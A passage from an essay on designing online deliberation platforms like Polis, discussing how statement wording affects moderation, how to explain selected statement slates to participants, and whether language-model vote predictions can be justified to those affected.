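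The wording of statements can matter as much as the selection rule. Small and colleagues report that opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. A moderator who treated these as the same point and kept only the first would have made an area of agreement look like a dispute.

Small and colleagues suggest showing participants similar statements while they type, so that they can vote on one of those instead of adding another. Slides by Wright describe plans for language models that recommend moderation decisions and help people write statements. Such models could save a lot of work, since moderating by hand is slow. It would be safer if the model only marked possible duplicates and votes decided whether to keep both. If the platform showed both statements to 50 people and eight of them voted differently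 on the two, it would have good reason to keep both.

#### Explaining the result

Participants are more likely to accept a slate if they can see how their votes led to it. Polis's map doesn't help everyone see this. Small and colleagues find that younger, more educated and more technically minded people often enjoy the map, but it puts others off. Organisers can therefore switch to a simpler view with only a few statements. The rules behind the map are even harder to follow, and Polis's published description and code seem to differ on how routing works.

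Greedy coverage is easier to explain. In the 100-participant example, the platform could show "approved by 60 people" next to A and "approved by 20 more" next to B. It could also tell each person which statements on the slate they approved, and ask those who approved none what was missing. With sparse votes, these numbers would be estimates, so the platform would have to give a margin of error for each.

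Adaptive questions need a longer explanation, because participants may want to know why they never saw a particular statement. A public log of each draw and its probabilities, with people's identities protected, would let outsiders check that the platform had followed its rules. Predicted votes are even harder to explain. Grossi argues that nobody can realistically repeat the computation behind a large language model's output, so an organiser can't fully justify it to the people affected. For important decisions, he would accept a somewhat worse method if participants could check it.
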